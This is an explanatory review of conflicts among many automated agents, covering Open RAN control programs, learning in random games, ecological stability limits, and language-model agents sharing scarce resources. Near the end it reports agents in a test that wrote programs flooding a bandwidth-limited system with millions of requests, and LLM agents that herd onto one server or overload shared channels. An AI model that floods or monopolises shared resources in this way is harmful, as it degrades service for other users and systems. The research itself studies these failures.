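In *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) count about 10,000 entries to check (20 × 20 × 5 × 5) for 20 programs with five shared parameters, far more than 950. Their count includes each pair of programs twice and also pairs every program with itself. Counting each pair of different programs once gives 190 × 25, or 4,750, combinations of two programs and the parameter each one sets. In 950 of these, both programs set the same parameter. The other 3,800 matter only if a change to one parameter affects the other program's results.

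Finding out what the 10,000 entries should be is much harder than looking them up, which a computer could do very quickly. In the 2026 prediction study, each batch of data took at least ten minutes to collect. At ten minutes a test, profiling 20 programs separately would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, testing every pair would take about 32 hours, and testing every group would take about 20 years, all for a single set of traffic and signal conditions. These testing times are why predicting joint behaviour from separate profiles is so attractive.

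But predictions for pairs of programs can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose a phone's signal is 2.5 decibels above the minimum, and three programs each try to lower the power by 1 decibel. Any two can do so safely, but all three will cut the phone off. PACIFISTA's severity scores cover only pairs, although operators can test a chosen group as if it were one program.

These counts assume that all the programs are different. If the 20 programs were five copies each of four types, the operator would need only four profiles and ten comparisons, six between different types and four between copies of the same type. Only the number of running copies of each type, from zero to five, would matter, so there would be 6⁴, or 1,296, possible mixes, including the one with nothing running. The work of checking for conflicts therefore depends much more on the number of types than on the number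 of programs. The harm need not follow this pattern, since the three programs that cut off the phone could all be copies of one type.

### Priority rules, bargaining and prediction

Brach del Prever and colleagues consider it impractical for an operator to replace all the programs with a single one that weighs every goal. That program would have to control thousands of components in real time, with too many combinations of actions and network conditions to explore. Most proposals instead keep the separate programs and add a way to handle conflicts between them.

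A priority rule is the simplest way to resolve these conflicts. The operator ranks the programs, and the controller blocks any request that conflicts with one from a higher-ranked program. The rule is quick and needs little computation, and researchers have tested it on physical equipment. But it also blocks requests from lower-ranked programs that would have done no harm.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, tried to avoid such unnecessary blocking. They simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices, with one program raising transmission power to improve coverage and another lowering it to save energy. Their triage method predicts the weakest signal in the cell if both requests are granted. If the prediction stays above the operator's minimum even after subtracting a generous margin for error, the controller accepts both requests. If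 it falls below the minimum even after adding that margin, the controller reduces or blocks the power cut. In uncertain cases, the controller holds back the power cut and waits for new measurements, for up to two half-second cycles.

| Policy | Throughput | Energy use | Decisions made with the signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every request | 68.40 Mbit/s | 4,512.7 J | 92.8% |
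| Coverage program always wins | 76.80 Mbit/s | 4,425.6 J | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 Mbit/s | 4,396.3 J | 58.2% |

Triage did best on all three measures, but the priority rule alone produced about 70 percent of the gain in throughput. It is still unclear how many of the interventions were unnecessary. In one run, the priority rule intervened in all 400 conflicts, while triage intervened in 280, postponed 101 and accepted only 19 unchanged. Wadud and colleagues report this as 30 percent fewer interventions, but postponements also hold back the energy-saving program, and counting them makes the reduction less than 5 percent. The signal in this simulated network was often too weak under every policy, so few power cuts were safe. A network with a stronger signal would probably have had more harmless conflicts.

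Bargaining methods look for a compromise between programs. Each program gives every setting a score for usefulness, and the controller picks the setting whose scores have the highest product. Suppose a coverage program scores high power at 9 and medium power at 5, while an energy-saving program scores them at 1 and 4. High power has the larger sum, 10 against 9, but medium power has the larger product, 20 against 9. The product leads to the same choice even if one program multiplies all its scores by three, whereas the sum may not.

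The coverage program can still get the setting it prefers by misreporting its values. If it reports a value of 2 for medium power instead of 5, the product for medium power falls to 8 and high power is chosen. The survey by Wadud and colleagues describes a five-cell simulation in which one program's false reports reduced overall performance by 10 percent. None of the 106 papers in the survey implements the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule or any other method that makes truthful reporting the best strategy. Control programs can rarely pay each other, and the value of a setting is uncertain. Direct negotiation between language-model agents would also be too slow for xApps. In one system in the survey, a language model took about 9 seconds to turn an operator's instruction into a policy.

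An operator that can measure the results itself doesn't need the programs to report their objectives. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) combines two opposing power requests according to how the operator weights speed and energy. A digital twin, a simulation of the live network, predicts the result of each possible blend. If its predictions become unreliable, the controller returns to the best setting that has already worked. In simulations with an accurate twin, this method fell short of the best possible score by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.159 for a method that always relies on the twin. With a severe error in the twin, the shortfalls were 0.55 and 11.19, respectively.

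Another approach is to choose which programs run at each moment. Cinemre and colleagues trained a scheduler to do this for programs that controlled power and spectrum, without retraining the programs. The simulated network carried the most data when the scheduler had a wider pool of programs to choose from. Having more agent types helped because the scheduler could leave out the ones that would clash.

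In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration...*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to make a similar choice at the level of the operator's goals. The agents select from 17 xApps to serve 19 goals and reject a new goal if the network can't meet it without failing an existing one. If a combination fails after deployment, another agent looks for the cause before the next attempt. Over ten test cases, the system accepted more than 15 times as many new goals as earlier methods. Refusing a goal avoids the conflict, but the operator has to do without what the goal was meant to achieve. PACIFISTA's blocking has the same drawback, and it may also keep out a program that would cause problems only at busy times.

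All these methods work only if the conflict is detected first. Rule-based detection looks up which programs control a parameter and which results it affects, so someone has to keep the list of links up to date. In a February 2026 paper, Wadud and colleagues instead trained neural networks to classify conflicts. They tested the networks on artificial data with 5 to 50 xApps and on a simulation of Dublin's network, where the learned method was 3.2 times faster than the rules and almost perfectly accurate. But the researchers also used rules to label the conflicts, so the high accuracy may mostly mean that the networks learned to reproduce those rules, which is easier than recognising a link that no engineer has listed.

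### What researchers have not tested

In their survey, Wadud and colleagues found no study that handles an implicit conflict from start to finish on a physical controller. That would mean detecting an unexpected side effect, identifying the program responsible, correcting the problem and confirming that the network had recovered. Finding the cause is particularly difficult because a surge in traffic or a change in radio conditions can look just like a conflict. Several methods cover some of these steps, but some detect the conflict only after it has affected users.

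Researchers also lack a common benchmark, so they can't easily tell whether bargaining works better than a learned method or a simple ranking. Of the 71 Open RAN papers in the survey, 41 rely on simulations and 19 use a controller or testbed. Most methods handle conflicts within a single controller. Much less work covers conflicts between controllers in different areas, or between slow rApps and fast xApps, where a fast program can undo a policy before the slow one updates it.

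The tests with up to 50 programs used artificial data, which Wadud and colleagues say can't establish how well a method would perform with real programs from many vendors. The tests also don't show how quickly the damage grows. To find out, researchers would have to add real programs to one network a few at a time, measure the total loss at each step, and compare the effect of adding extra copies with that of adding new types.

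## Learning agents in randomly generated games

Adding agent types to a working system one at a time would be slow and expensive, but researchers can more easily study the effect in randomly generated games. They draw every player's payoffs at random, let the players learn, and look at what happens in a typical game. Each player has its own payoffs and counts as a separate type, so adding a player always adds a type. The types differ only in their objectives, because all the players learn in the same way.

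### Two players who learn from experience

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies two players who learn while playing the same game repeatedly. Each player has 50 possible moves. For each of the 2,500 combinations of moves, each player's payoff is drawn at random from a bell curve and then stays fixed.

Each player keeps a score for every move. After each round it reduces all its old scores by a fraction α, then adds to each move's score what that move would have earned on average against the other player's current mix of moves. For Alice's move *i*, the rule is

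*Qᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − α) *Qᵢ*(*t*) + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ *xⱼ*(*t*),

where Πᵢⱼ is her payoff when Bob plays *j*, and *xⱼ* is the probability that he does. She then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β*Qᵢ*).

The parameter α measures how fast a player forgets. At α = 0.01, a payoff keeps 37 percent of its weight after 100 rounds, while at α = 0.1 it keeps almost none. The parameter β measures how strongly the player reacts to its scores. At β = 0.05, a player picks a move about 2.7 times as often as one that scores 20 points lower, and at β = 0 it picks at random. If one move steadily pays more than another, its lead in score grows to 1/α times the difference in payoff, so a long memory has much the same effect as a strong reaction. The ratio α/β therefore matters most.

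A third parameter, Γ, is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At −1 the game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice wins. At 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at 1 they are identical.

Alice and Bob usually settled on fixed mixes of moves when the game was close to zero-sum and their memories were short. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, their mixes often cycled or changed chaotically, so that nobody could predict them far ahead. In the most complicated case shown, a move could be very likely for a while and later have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

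The reason is easier to see in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, one player wants to switch. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found that players who react quickly keep switching in a cycle. Players who forget quickly or react weakly do settle, but possibly far from the equilibrium. Settling doesn't show that agents are doing well, since an agent that ignores its payoffs will also settle. Agents can also oscillate without learning, as did the radio programs that moved a base station's spectrum back and forth.

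### What happens as players are added

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to *p* players. When payoffs are unrelated, the players reliably settle on a single resting point only if

α/β > √(e(*p* − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

| Players | α/β must exceed | Strongest reaction β allowed if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.061 |
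| 5 | 3.30 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.006 |

Players with a ratio of 5 would settle in a group of ten but not in a group of eleven. Any fixed way of learning stops settling above some group size, and in this sense the region where learning settles shrinks to nothing as the group grows. With opposed payoffs, the boundary of that region approaches the same formula in larger groups. Two players in a zero-sum game settle if they forget at all, but with three or more players, forgetting a little does not guarantee that they settle.

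When payoffs are positively correlated, adding players typically leads to many possible resting points rather than chaos, and the starting position determines which one the players reach. A system like this would look stable but might behave quite differently after a restart.

Players become less likely to settle as their number grows, even though each pair is less opposed. More than two players cannot all be complete opponents of one another. If the payoffs of ten players always add up to zero, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is only −1/9, and for 100 players it is about −0.01.

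The simulations covered only two to five players, and in the five-player games each player had just four moves. Ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion payoffs. The figures for larger groups come from a calculation that assumes an unlimited number of moves. In the five-player simulations, the players settled in some cases where the formula predicted they wouldn't.

The model also gives little information about how much total payoff is lost. In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero whatever the players do, so chaos cannot reduce the total. In other games the total payoff fluctuates, with quiet periods and sudden bursts, but Sanders and colleagues studied how predictable a group is and did not compare its total payoff with the best available.

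### Other ways of learning

Other learning rules also fail to settle. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for loops like the one in matching pennies, in which the players' best replies to each other lead back to where they started. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7 percent of two-player games had no such loop. The share of loops in a game was a good predictor of how often six different learning rules failed to settle.

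But the order in which players move can matter more than how many there are. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which one player at a time switches to its best move. When the players took turns in a fixed order, the chance of settling fell towards zero as the number of players grew. When the next player was chosen at random, games with three or more players settled almost every time if they had a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises. About 63 percent of large random games have one. A fixed order can keep the players in a loop forever, while a random order eventually breaks the loop because someone moves out of turn.

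*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result for players who may move at the same time. In each round, every player either switches to its best move or, with some probability, keeps its current one. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share in which this process can fail to reach one shrinks exponentially as players are added. The proof required many more players than moves. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026), showed that the share still vanishes as players are added, however many moves each player has. Even with three players and a very large number of moves, the share is about 1.3 percent.

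Adding types therefore makes these players more likely to settle. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result of Sanders and colleagues because the players behave differently. In Sanders and colleagues' model, players adjust their probabilities smoothly, with no randomness to move them out of a loop. Johnston's players wander until they happen to reach a pure equilibrium, and then they stay there.

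Play may wander for a very long time before it reaches an equilibrium, and Johnston and colleagues do not estimate how long. Thirty players with two moves each have about a billion combinations of moves, and on average only one of these is a pure equilibrium. In three-player simulations, Heinrich and colleagues found that play reached equilibrium more often, but took longer to do so, when the order of play was more random. Random delays are a simple way to break up loops in a small group of agents, but in a large group they may take too long to work.

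### Why no learning rule works in every game

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had already shown that no rule leads to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one if each player uses only its own preferences and the moves in the last round. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved a broader impossibility result that covers Nash equilibria in general, including those in which players randomise. It applies to every rule that smoothly adjusts the players' probabilities of choosing each move, without using chance or a record of past play.

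The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors with two players and three moves each. Its equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all possible mixes of moves has no hole. A rule that drew every starting point smoothly into the loop would in effect shrink a solid ball onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. So some starting points must never reach an equilibrium.

The theorem depends on a strict definition of convergence. A rule could pick one equilibrium and steer the players straight towards it from wherever they are. The players would get there, but the rule fails the definition because tiny errors could push them along the loop, away from the chosen equilibrium, and the rule would then bring them back through points that are not equilibria. This could happen over and over. The game is also unusual. In nearly all games, the equilibria are separate points and the straight-line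 rule meets the definition.

That rule is not a useful model of learning, because it needs the equilibrium in advance. No known method finds an equilibrium quickly in every game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) suspect that this difficulty is the real obstacle to learning an equilibrium. They conjecture that if a rule reached equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were quick to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy. They proved versions of this for particular kinds of rules, but the general conjecture is still open.

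Milionis and colleagues found a set of games in which no rule of this kind converges even to an approximate equilibrium. A randomly drawn game has some chance of being in this set. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their proof method works for approximation errors of up to about 0.09.

Two players with three moves each are enough for this to happen. The theorem is a reason not to assume that learning agents will reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't show how the problem grows.

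### May's limit on the number of types

In 1972, the ecologist Robert May asked whether a large ecosystem could be stable if its species affected each other at random, and he calculated how stability changes with the number of species. Most ecologists then believed that ecosystems with more species were more stable.

Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, set out his argument. Take a system at rest and disturb it slightly. Left to itself, each type would return to normal at a rate of 1. But each type is also affected by any other with probability *C*, called the connectance, and the size of the effect is a random number, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of *s*. For a large number of types *S*, the system is almost certain to return to rest if

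*s*√(*SC*) < 1,

and almost certain to move away from it if the left side is greater than 1.

With *s* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.5, the limit is 50 types. With that many types, about 25 others influence each type, with a typical strength of 0.2. These influences would add up to 5 if they all had the same sign. Because their signs are random, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.2 × √25 = 1, which just matches the type's own tendency to recover. Halving the connectance *C* raises the limit to 100 types, and halving the strength *s* raises it to 200.

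A species consists of many interchangeable animals, so *S* counts types, not individuals. Extra individuals of a type matter only if they change how strongly that type affects the others. Allesina and Tang point out that the criteria hold for any system of differential equations at equilibrium, so they also apply outside ecology. To apply them to a group of AI agents, someone would first have to measure *s* and *C*.

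The limit also changes greatly if the influences follow a pattern. The table keeps *s* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.5. The figure for pairs that restrain each other comes from a formula in *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), and the other figures come from Allesina and Tang's formulas. The smaller limits are rough because most of the formulas assume many types.

| How two types affect each other's activity | Limit on types |
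|---|---|
| One boosts the other, which restrains it in return | 378 |
| Random | 50 |
| Both restrain each other | 28 |
| Some pairs boost each other, others restrain each other | 18 |
| Both boost each other | 13 |

In the most stable arrangement, heavier traffic triggers a program that limits traffic, so a disturbance fades. A disturbance grows when the two boost each other.

These effects are changes in how much each type does, not in how well it achieves its objective. In the shared office, the heating agent responds to more cooling with more heating, and the cooling agent responds to more heating with more cooling. Each increases the other's activity, so they belong in the least stable row even though their objectives conflict. The table therefore does not show that conflict is stabilising or that cooperation is dangerous.

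Realistic interaction patterns can lower the limit on a stable system's size as well as raise it. When Allesina and Tang arranged predators and prey according to a standard model of food webs, the largest stable system was roughly 50 to 60 percent smaller than with random pairings. Yet many large ecosystems have lasted a long time. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer infer from this that real ecosystems are not typical of random ones, and ecologists are still working out why. A group of agents that people designed to work together may be just as atypical.

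### The chance of a change that helps everyone

Even if a system is stable, its agents may want to change it. Suppose they share ten adjustable parameters, such as power levels and antenna angles, and are considering a small change to them. Each objective has a preferred direction, the combination of adjustments that would improve it fastest. A small change helps an objective if the direction of the change is less than 90 degrees from the preferred direction. As *From bocce to positivity* (2014) explains in geometric terms, one change can help every objective only if all the preferred directions lie in the same half of the space.

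In 1963 the mathematician J. G. Wendel calculated the chance that some change helps every objective, assuming that the directions in which the objectives improve are random and independent, with opposite directions equally likely. Each objective divides the possible changes into those that help it and those that hurt it. With three objectives and two parameters, the dividing lines are three lines through the current setting, which create six regions. There are eight conceivable patterns of which objectives gain and which lose, so two never occur. By symmetry, all eight patterns are equally likely to be missing, so the chance that some change helps all three objectives is 6/8, or 75 percent.

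For *N* objectives and *d* parameters, the same argument gives the formula in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021). The chance equals that of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With ten parameters, the results are:

| Objectives | Chance that some small change improves all of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
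| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

The chance that the agents can agree is always 50 percent when there are twice as many objectives as parameters. To keep the same room for agreement, the agents would need the number of parameters they can adjust to grow at about the same rate as the number of objectives.

Adding an agent with an existing objective makes no difference here, whether it is a copy or a new design, because it has the same preferred direction as the agents that already have that objective. This is the clearest case in which the number of objectives matters rather than the number of agents. A thousand agents with ten objectives between them can always find a change that helps them all, while thirty agents with thirty objectives almost never can.

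A low chance of unanimous improvement means that most settings are already locally Pareto optimal, so any small change that helps one agent hurts another. The agents may still be doing well in these settings. With 30 random objectives, agents who each had a veto in a negotiation would fail to agree on any small change about 97 percent of the time.

Real objectives are rarely independent, and even a modest common interest changes the figures. Suppose all 30 preferred directions share a component twice as large as the typical random component along any one parameter. A change in the shared direction helps any given objective about 98 percent of the time, and it helps all 30 about half the time, compared with 3 percent without the shared component. Correlation can also make conflict worse. If just two agents want exactly opposite changes, no change can help both, however many parameters there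 are.

### Games that settle at any size

In some games the objectives are compatible enough that the number of types doesn't matter. A potential game has a quantity, the potential, that rises whenever a player gains by changing its own move. If players switch one at a time and only when they gain, they can never return to an earlier combination of moves. The number of combinations is finite, so the players must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues note that the order of play hardly matters, as long as everyone who can gain gets a turn.

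For example, suppose eight agents choose between two servers, and the delay on each server equals its number of users. Five agents use one server and three use the other. The delays each server would have with one user, two users and so on, up to its current number, add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 on the busier server and 1 + 2 + 3 on the other, for a total of 21. If an agent moves to the quieter server, its delay falls from 5 to 4, and the total falls from 21 to 20. The total always falls by exactly as much as the moving agent's delay, so agents that move one at a time, and only to reduce their own delay, can never return to an earlier arrangement.

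Random games almost never have a potential. Johnston and colleagues showed that among random games with a pure equilibrium, the share without loops, which includes all potential games, falls faster than exponentially as players are added. But people who design systems for agents can choose rules that create a potential, so results about typical random games may describe the systems that nobody designed to have one.

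Even in a potential game, agents may fail to settle if many react at once. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) describe a large population choosing between two resources that each get worse with use. If the resources are equally good, the population settles only when its size times the strength of each agent's reaction is at most 8, so doubling the population halves the strongest reaction that still lets it settle. Above this limit, too many agents switch at once to whichever resource is currently better, and the swings can become cycles or chaos, although average use over time still matches the equilibrium. These agents all have the same objective and design, so increasing the number of agents can be enough to destabilize a system.

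Having more players can also make an equilibrium easier to reach. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied players who all switch to their best moves at the same time. Two players with many moves quickly end up alternating between two combinations of moves. In simulations, three or more players usually reached an equilibrium quickly. The same happened in games without an exact potential, provided the players' payoffs were sufficiently correlated.

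A potential guarantees that agents can reach an equilibrium, but the equilibrium may be a bad one. For example, the heating and cooling agents in the shared office are playing a potential game. While the room is between their two target temperatures, any change that benefits one agent increases the total heating and cooling, so they reliably settle at the worst outcome, with both systems at full power.

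## Devices with different language models sharing one channel

Monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers may share one wireless channel in a hospital ward. If too many transmit at once, urgent alerts can arrive late or not at all. Each device has the same kind of objective, to get its own data through, but the manufacturers may install different language models to decide when to transmit.

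In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested how a mix of language models affects a group of agents sharing a resource. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They ran models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families with at most 410 million parameters, small enough for a modest device to run without an internet connection. Johnson could switch the variety of models and the agents' ability to learn on and off separately, which nobody can do with a shoal of fish or a human crowd.

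### How each agent decides

In each round, an agent's model receives the number of requests in recent rounds, as a string such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. A separate program, which knows the capacity, adds up the probabilities that the model gives to every number from zero up to the capacity. The sum, *f*, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. The agent then makes a request with probability

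*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*),

where *p* is the agent's disposition, a number from 0 to 1. If the forecast is 30 percent, an agent with *p* = 1 follows it and makes a request 30 percent of the time. An agent with *p* = 0 does the opposite and makes one 70 percent of the time. At *p* = 0.5 the model has no influence, because the agent makes a request half the time whatever the forecast.

If the requests fit within the capacity, every agent that made a request scores +1 and every agent that held back scores −1. If the requests exceed the capacity, the resource is overloaded and the scores are reversed. Agents that learn adjust *p* in small random steps as they receive scores.

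Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the most elaborate, an added program groups agents with similar dispositions, and each group influences its members.

| Level | Models | Learning | Grouping | Overload when capacity is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Highest |
| 3 | Different | No | No | Between levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No | Higher than level 5 |
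| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | Lower than level 4 |

Johnson ran each population with different models 20 times at each capacity. Each run lasted 500 rounds, of which Johnson discarded the first 50. The figures for levels 1 and 2 come from formulas.

The ranking changed when capacity reached about half the number of agents. Below that point, combining different models with learning caused far more overloads than level 1. Above it, the same combination brought overload close to zero. The ranking changed at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson, who co-founded a firm that advises on AI deployment, concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations should run diverse models that learn.

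### Comparing the agents with coins

The advice for scarce capacity rests on level 1, which is not really a group of identical language models. Each agent there flips a coin weighted so that it makes a request with probability *C*/*N*, the capacity divided by the number of agents. With seven agents and a capacity of 2, the chance of more than two requests is

1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

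Whoever weights the coin must know both the capacity and the number of agents to do it correctly. The other agents know neither. The program uses the capacity to turn their forecasts into decisions, but nothing steers their total demand towards the capacity.

A fairer comparison for agents without that information is a coin with even odds. The same kind of calculation gives the overload rate for both coins:

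| Capacity | Coins weighted to *C*/*N* | Coins with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The even coins reproduce Johnson's main result. They do much worse than the weighted coins when capacity is scarce and much better when it is plentiful, and the switch comes when capacity is about half the number of agents. Johnson's most elaborate agents behaved similarly. When capacity was 1, they overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet they made only about 3 or 4 requests on average when there was room for more. The crossover may therefore reflect little more than roughly half the agents making a request in any round. With a capacity of 6, that would avoid almost every overload but leave two or three places empty.

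Comparing the two populations that learn without grouping shows the effect of variety more clearly. When capacity was scarce, the population with different models overloaded the resource less than the one with identical models, which did worst in the experiment. Johnson's summary, that diversity and learning both increase overload, holds only in comparison with the weighted coin, though learning did increase overload among agents with different models.

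The effects of model and disposition are also hard to separate, because the GPT-2 agents started with the highest values of *p* and the Pythia agents with the lowest. Disposition seems to have mattered more than which company made the model. When groups formed, the smaller OPT model regularly joined the Pythia agents, whose dispositions were close to its own, rather than the other OPT model. The crossover still appeared when Johnson drew the starting dispositions at random.

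These agents are of different types because their designs differ, but they all share the same scoring rule, so a ventilator alarm would count no more than a routine temperature reading. The experiment also goes straight from identical models to the full mixture, so it cannot show the effect of each additional type.

### Why the size of the blocs matters

According to Johnson, grouping reduces overload under scarcity because it limits how large a herd of agents can become. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If each group acted as a bloc and flipped its own fair coin, the variance of total demand would be a quarter of the sum of the squared group sizes. For this split the sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven moved together.

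But smaller swings reduce overload only if average demand fits within the capacity. With fair coins, the average is 3.5 requests. If the capacity is 2, a single bloc of seven overloads the channel 50 percent of the time. Blocs of three, three and one overload it 75 percent of the time, because demand stays within capacity only when neither larger bloc makes requests. Seven separate agents overload it 77 percent of the time. If the capacity is 5, overload instead becomes less frequent as the agents are divided, falling from 50 percent for the single bloc to 25 percent for the three blocs and 6 percent for the separate agents.

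Replacing separate agents with small blocs therefore lowers overload slightly when capacity is scarce and raises it when capacity is plentiful. Johnson found the same pattern when adding groups to populations of agents that were already learning. In populations of 15, grouping cut overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10. This is probably because blocs make demand swing more than separate agents do, which helps only when typical demand is already above capacity.

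### Winning without using the resource

With a capacity of 1, the agents that followed their forecasts in the most elaborate population won 84.2 percent of rounds, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent. An agent wins by using the resource when there is room or by staying out when it is overloaded. There was room in only 8.5 percent of rounds, so these agents must have won at least 75.7 percent of rounds by staying out. They stayed out because their models forecast crowding, while the agents that did the opposite of their forecasts overloaded the resource. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting while the system fails, but in the hospital ward the "winners" would be devices that hardly ever sent data.

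Under this scoring rule, the agents' total score can be higher when the channel fails from overload. With a capacity of 2, two requests are ideal for the hospital, but two agents win and five lose, for a total of −3. A third request overloads the channel, but four agents now win and three lose, for a total of +1.

Agents that respond well to these scores will therefore overload the channel more often than the weighted coin does. In the equilibrium where all seven agents make requests with the same probability, that probability is about 34 percent, and the channel is overloaded in about 45 percent of rounds, compared with 32 percent under the weighted coin. The difference comes from the agents' objective, so better reasoning would not remove it.

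### The companion study with larger models

A month before Johnson's paper, Mori and Johnson (2026) reported a similar game with commercial models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They used the same scores in 43 runs, each with three or four agents. In this version, they told the agents the capacity and the number of players, and asked them to maximise their own scores.

With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) caused an overload in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent. Agents using the weighted coin would do so in 31.25 percent, but this is again a demanding standard for agents trying to score points. In the equilibrium where all four request with the same probability, each makes a request about 65 percent of the time, and an overload occurs in 57 percent of rounds.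 The smaller models were slightly below that figure and the larger ones well above it.

Mori and Johnson warn that the comparison between large and small models is not well controlled, because the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how randomness was added. In groups of three large-model agents with a capacity of 1, overload was 25 percent when the prompt described every agent as cautious and 89 percent when it described every agent as optimistic. This 64-point gap is more than three times the gap between large and small models.

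About a quarter of the agents across the study were cautious and made few requests, and their longest spells without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them never obtained it in 100 rounds. An operator that monitored only overloads would miss these failures.

### When agents are too alike

Mori and Johnson suspect that larger models do badly because they draw the same conclusions from the same history. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested the effect of this sameness more directly, and with newer models, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

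In the final test, nine agents each had one job to finish and one chance left to submit it. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as broken, but all nine agents saw a record of a job that A had just completed. They received identical text and could not see each other's choices. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so about six jobs succeeded and B sat unused. This was miscoordination, because if two of the nine had gone to B, both would have succeeded, and the seven left at A would each have had a 6/7 chance instead of 6/9.

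Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups, each of the nine agents received a different number, and in others, all nine received the same number.

| Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

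The share of agents choosing A was almost the same whether the numbers matched or not. The improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. Agents with the same model and the same kind of objective can therefore spread out if their inputs differ, so a system can get the benefit of variety without a second agent type. Different numbers did not help Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, which all chose A whatever numbers they received. Crowding did no harm when there were only six jobs, or when the agents had a second chance to submit them.

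Anthropic found a more extreme failure in August 2026, when it tested agents on managing job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Sameness is probably only part of the explanation for that flood. An agent that asks more often than its rivals may get more jobs through, so agents built on different models would also have a reason to ask often. Another of Anthropic's tests shows the effect of sameness without rivalry. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but whether the agents would follow those rules depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

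The proportion of agents running each model can matter more than the number of different models. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 11 agents chose between two sides. Each agent on the less crowded side gained a point, and every other agent lost one. The researchers varied how many agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than the smaller Flash-Lite. The table shows how much the split between the sides varied, on a scale where 11 agents choosing by fair coin flips would score 1.

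| Agents running Pro, out of 11 | Variation in the split | Pro's average score minus Flash-Lite's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.89 | +0.11 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1.60 | −0.33 |
| 11 | 2.59 | – |

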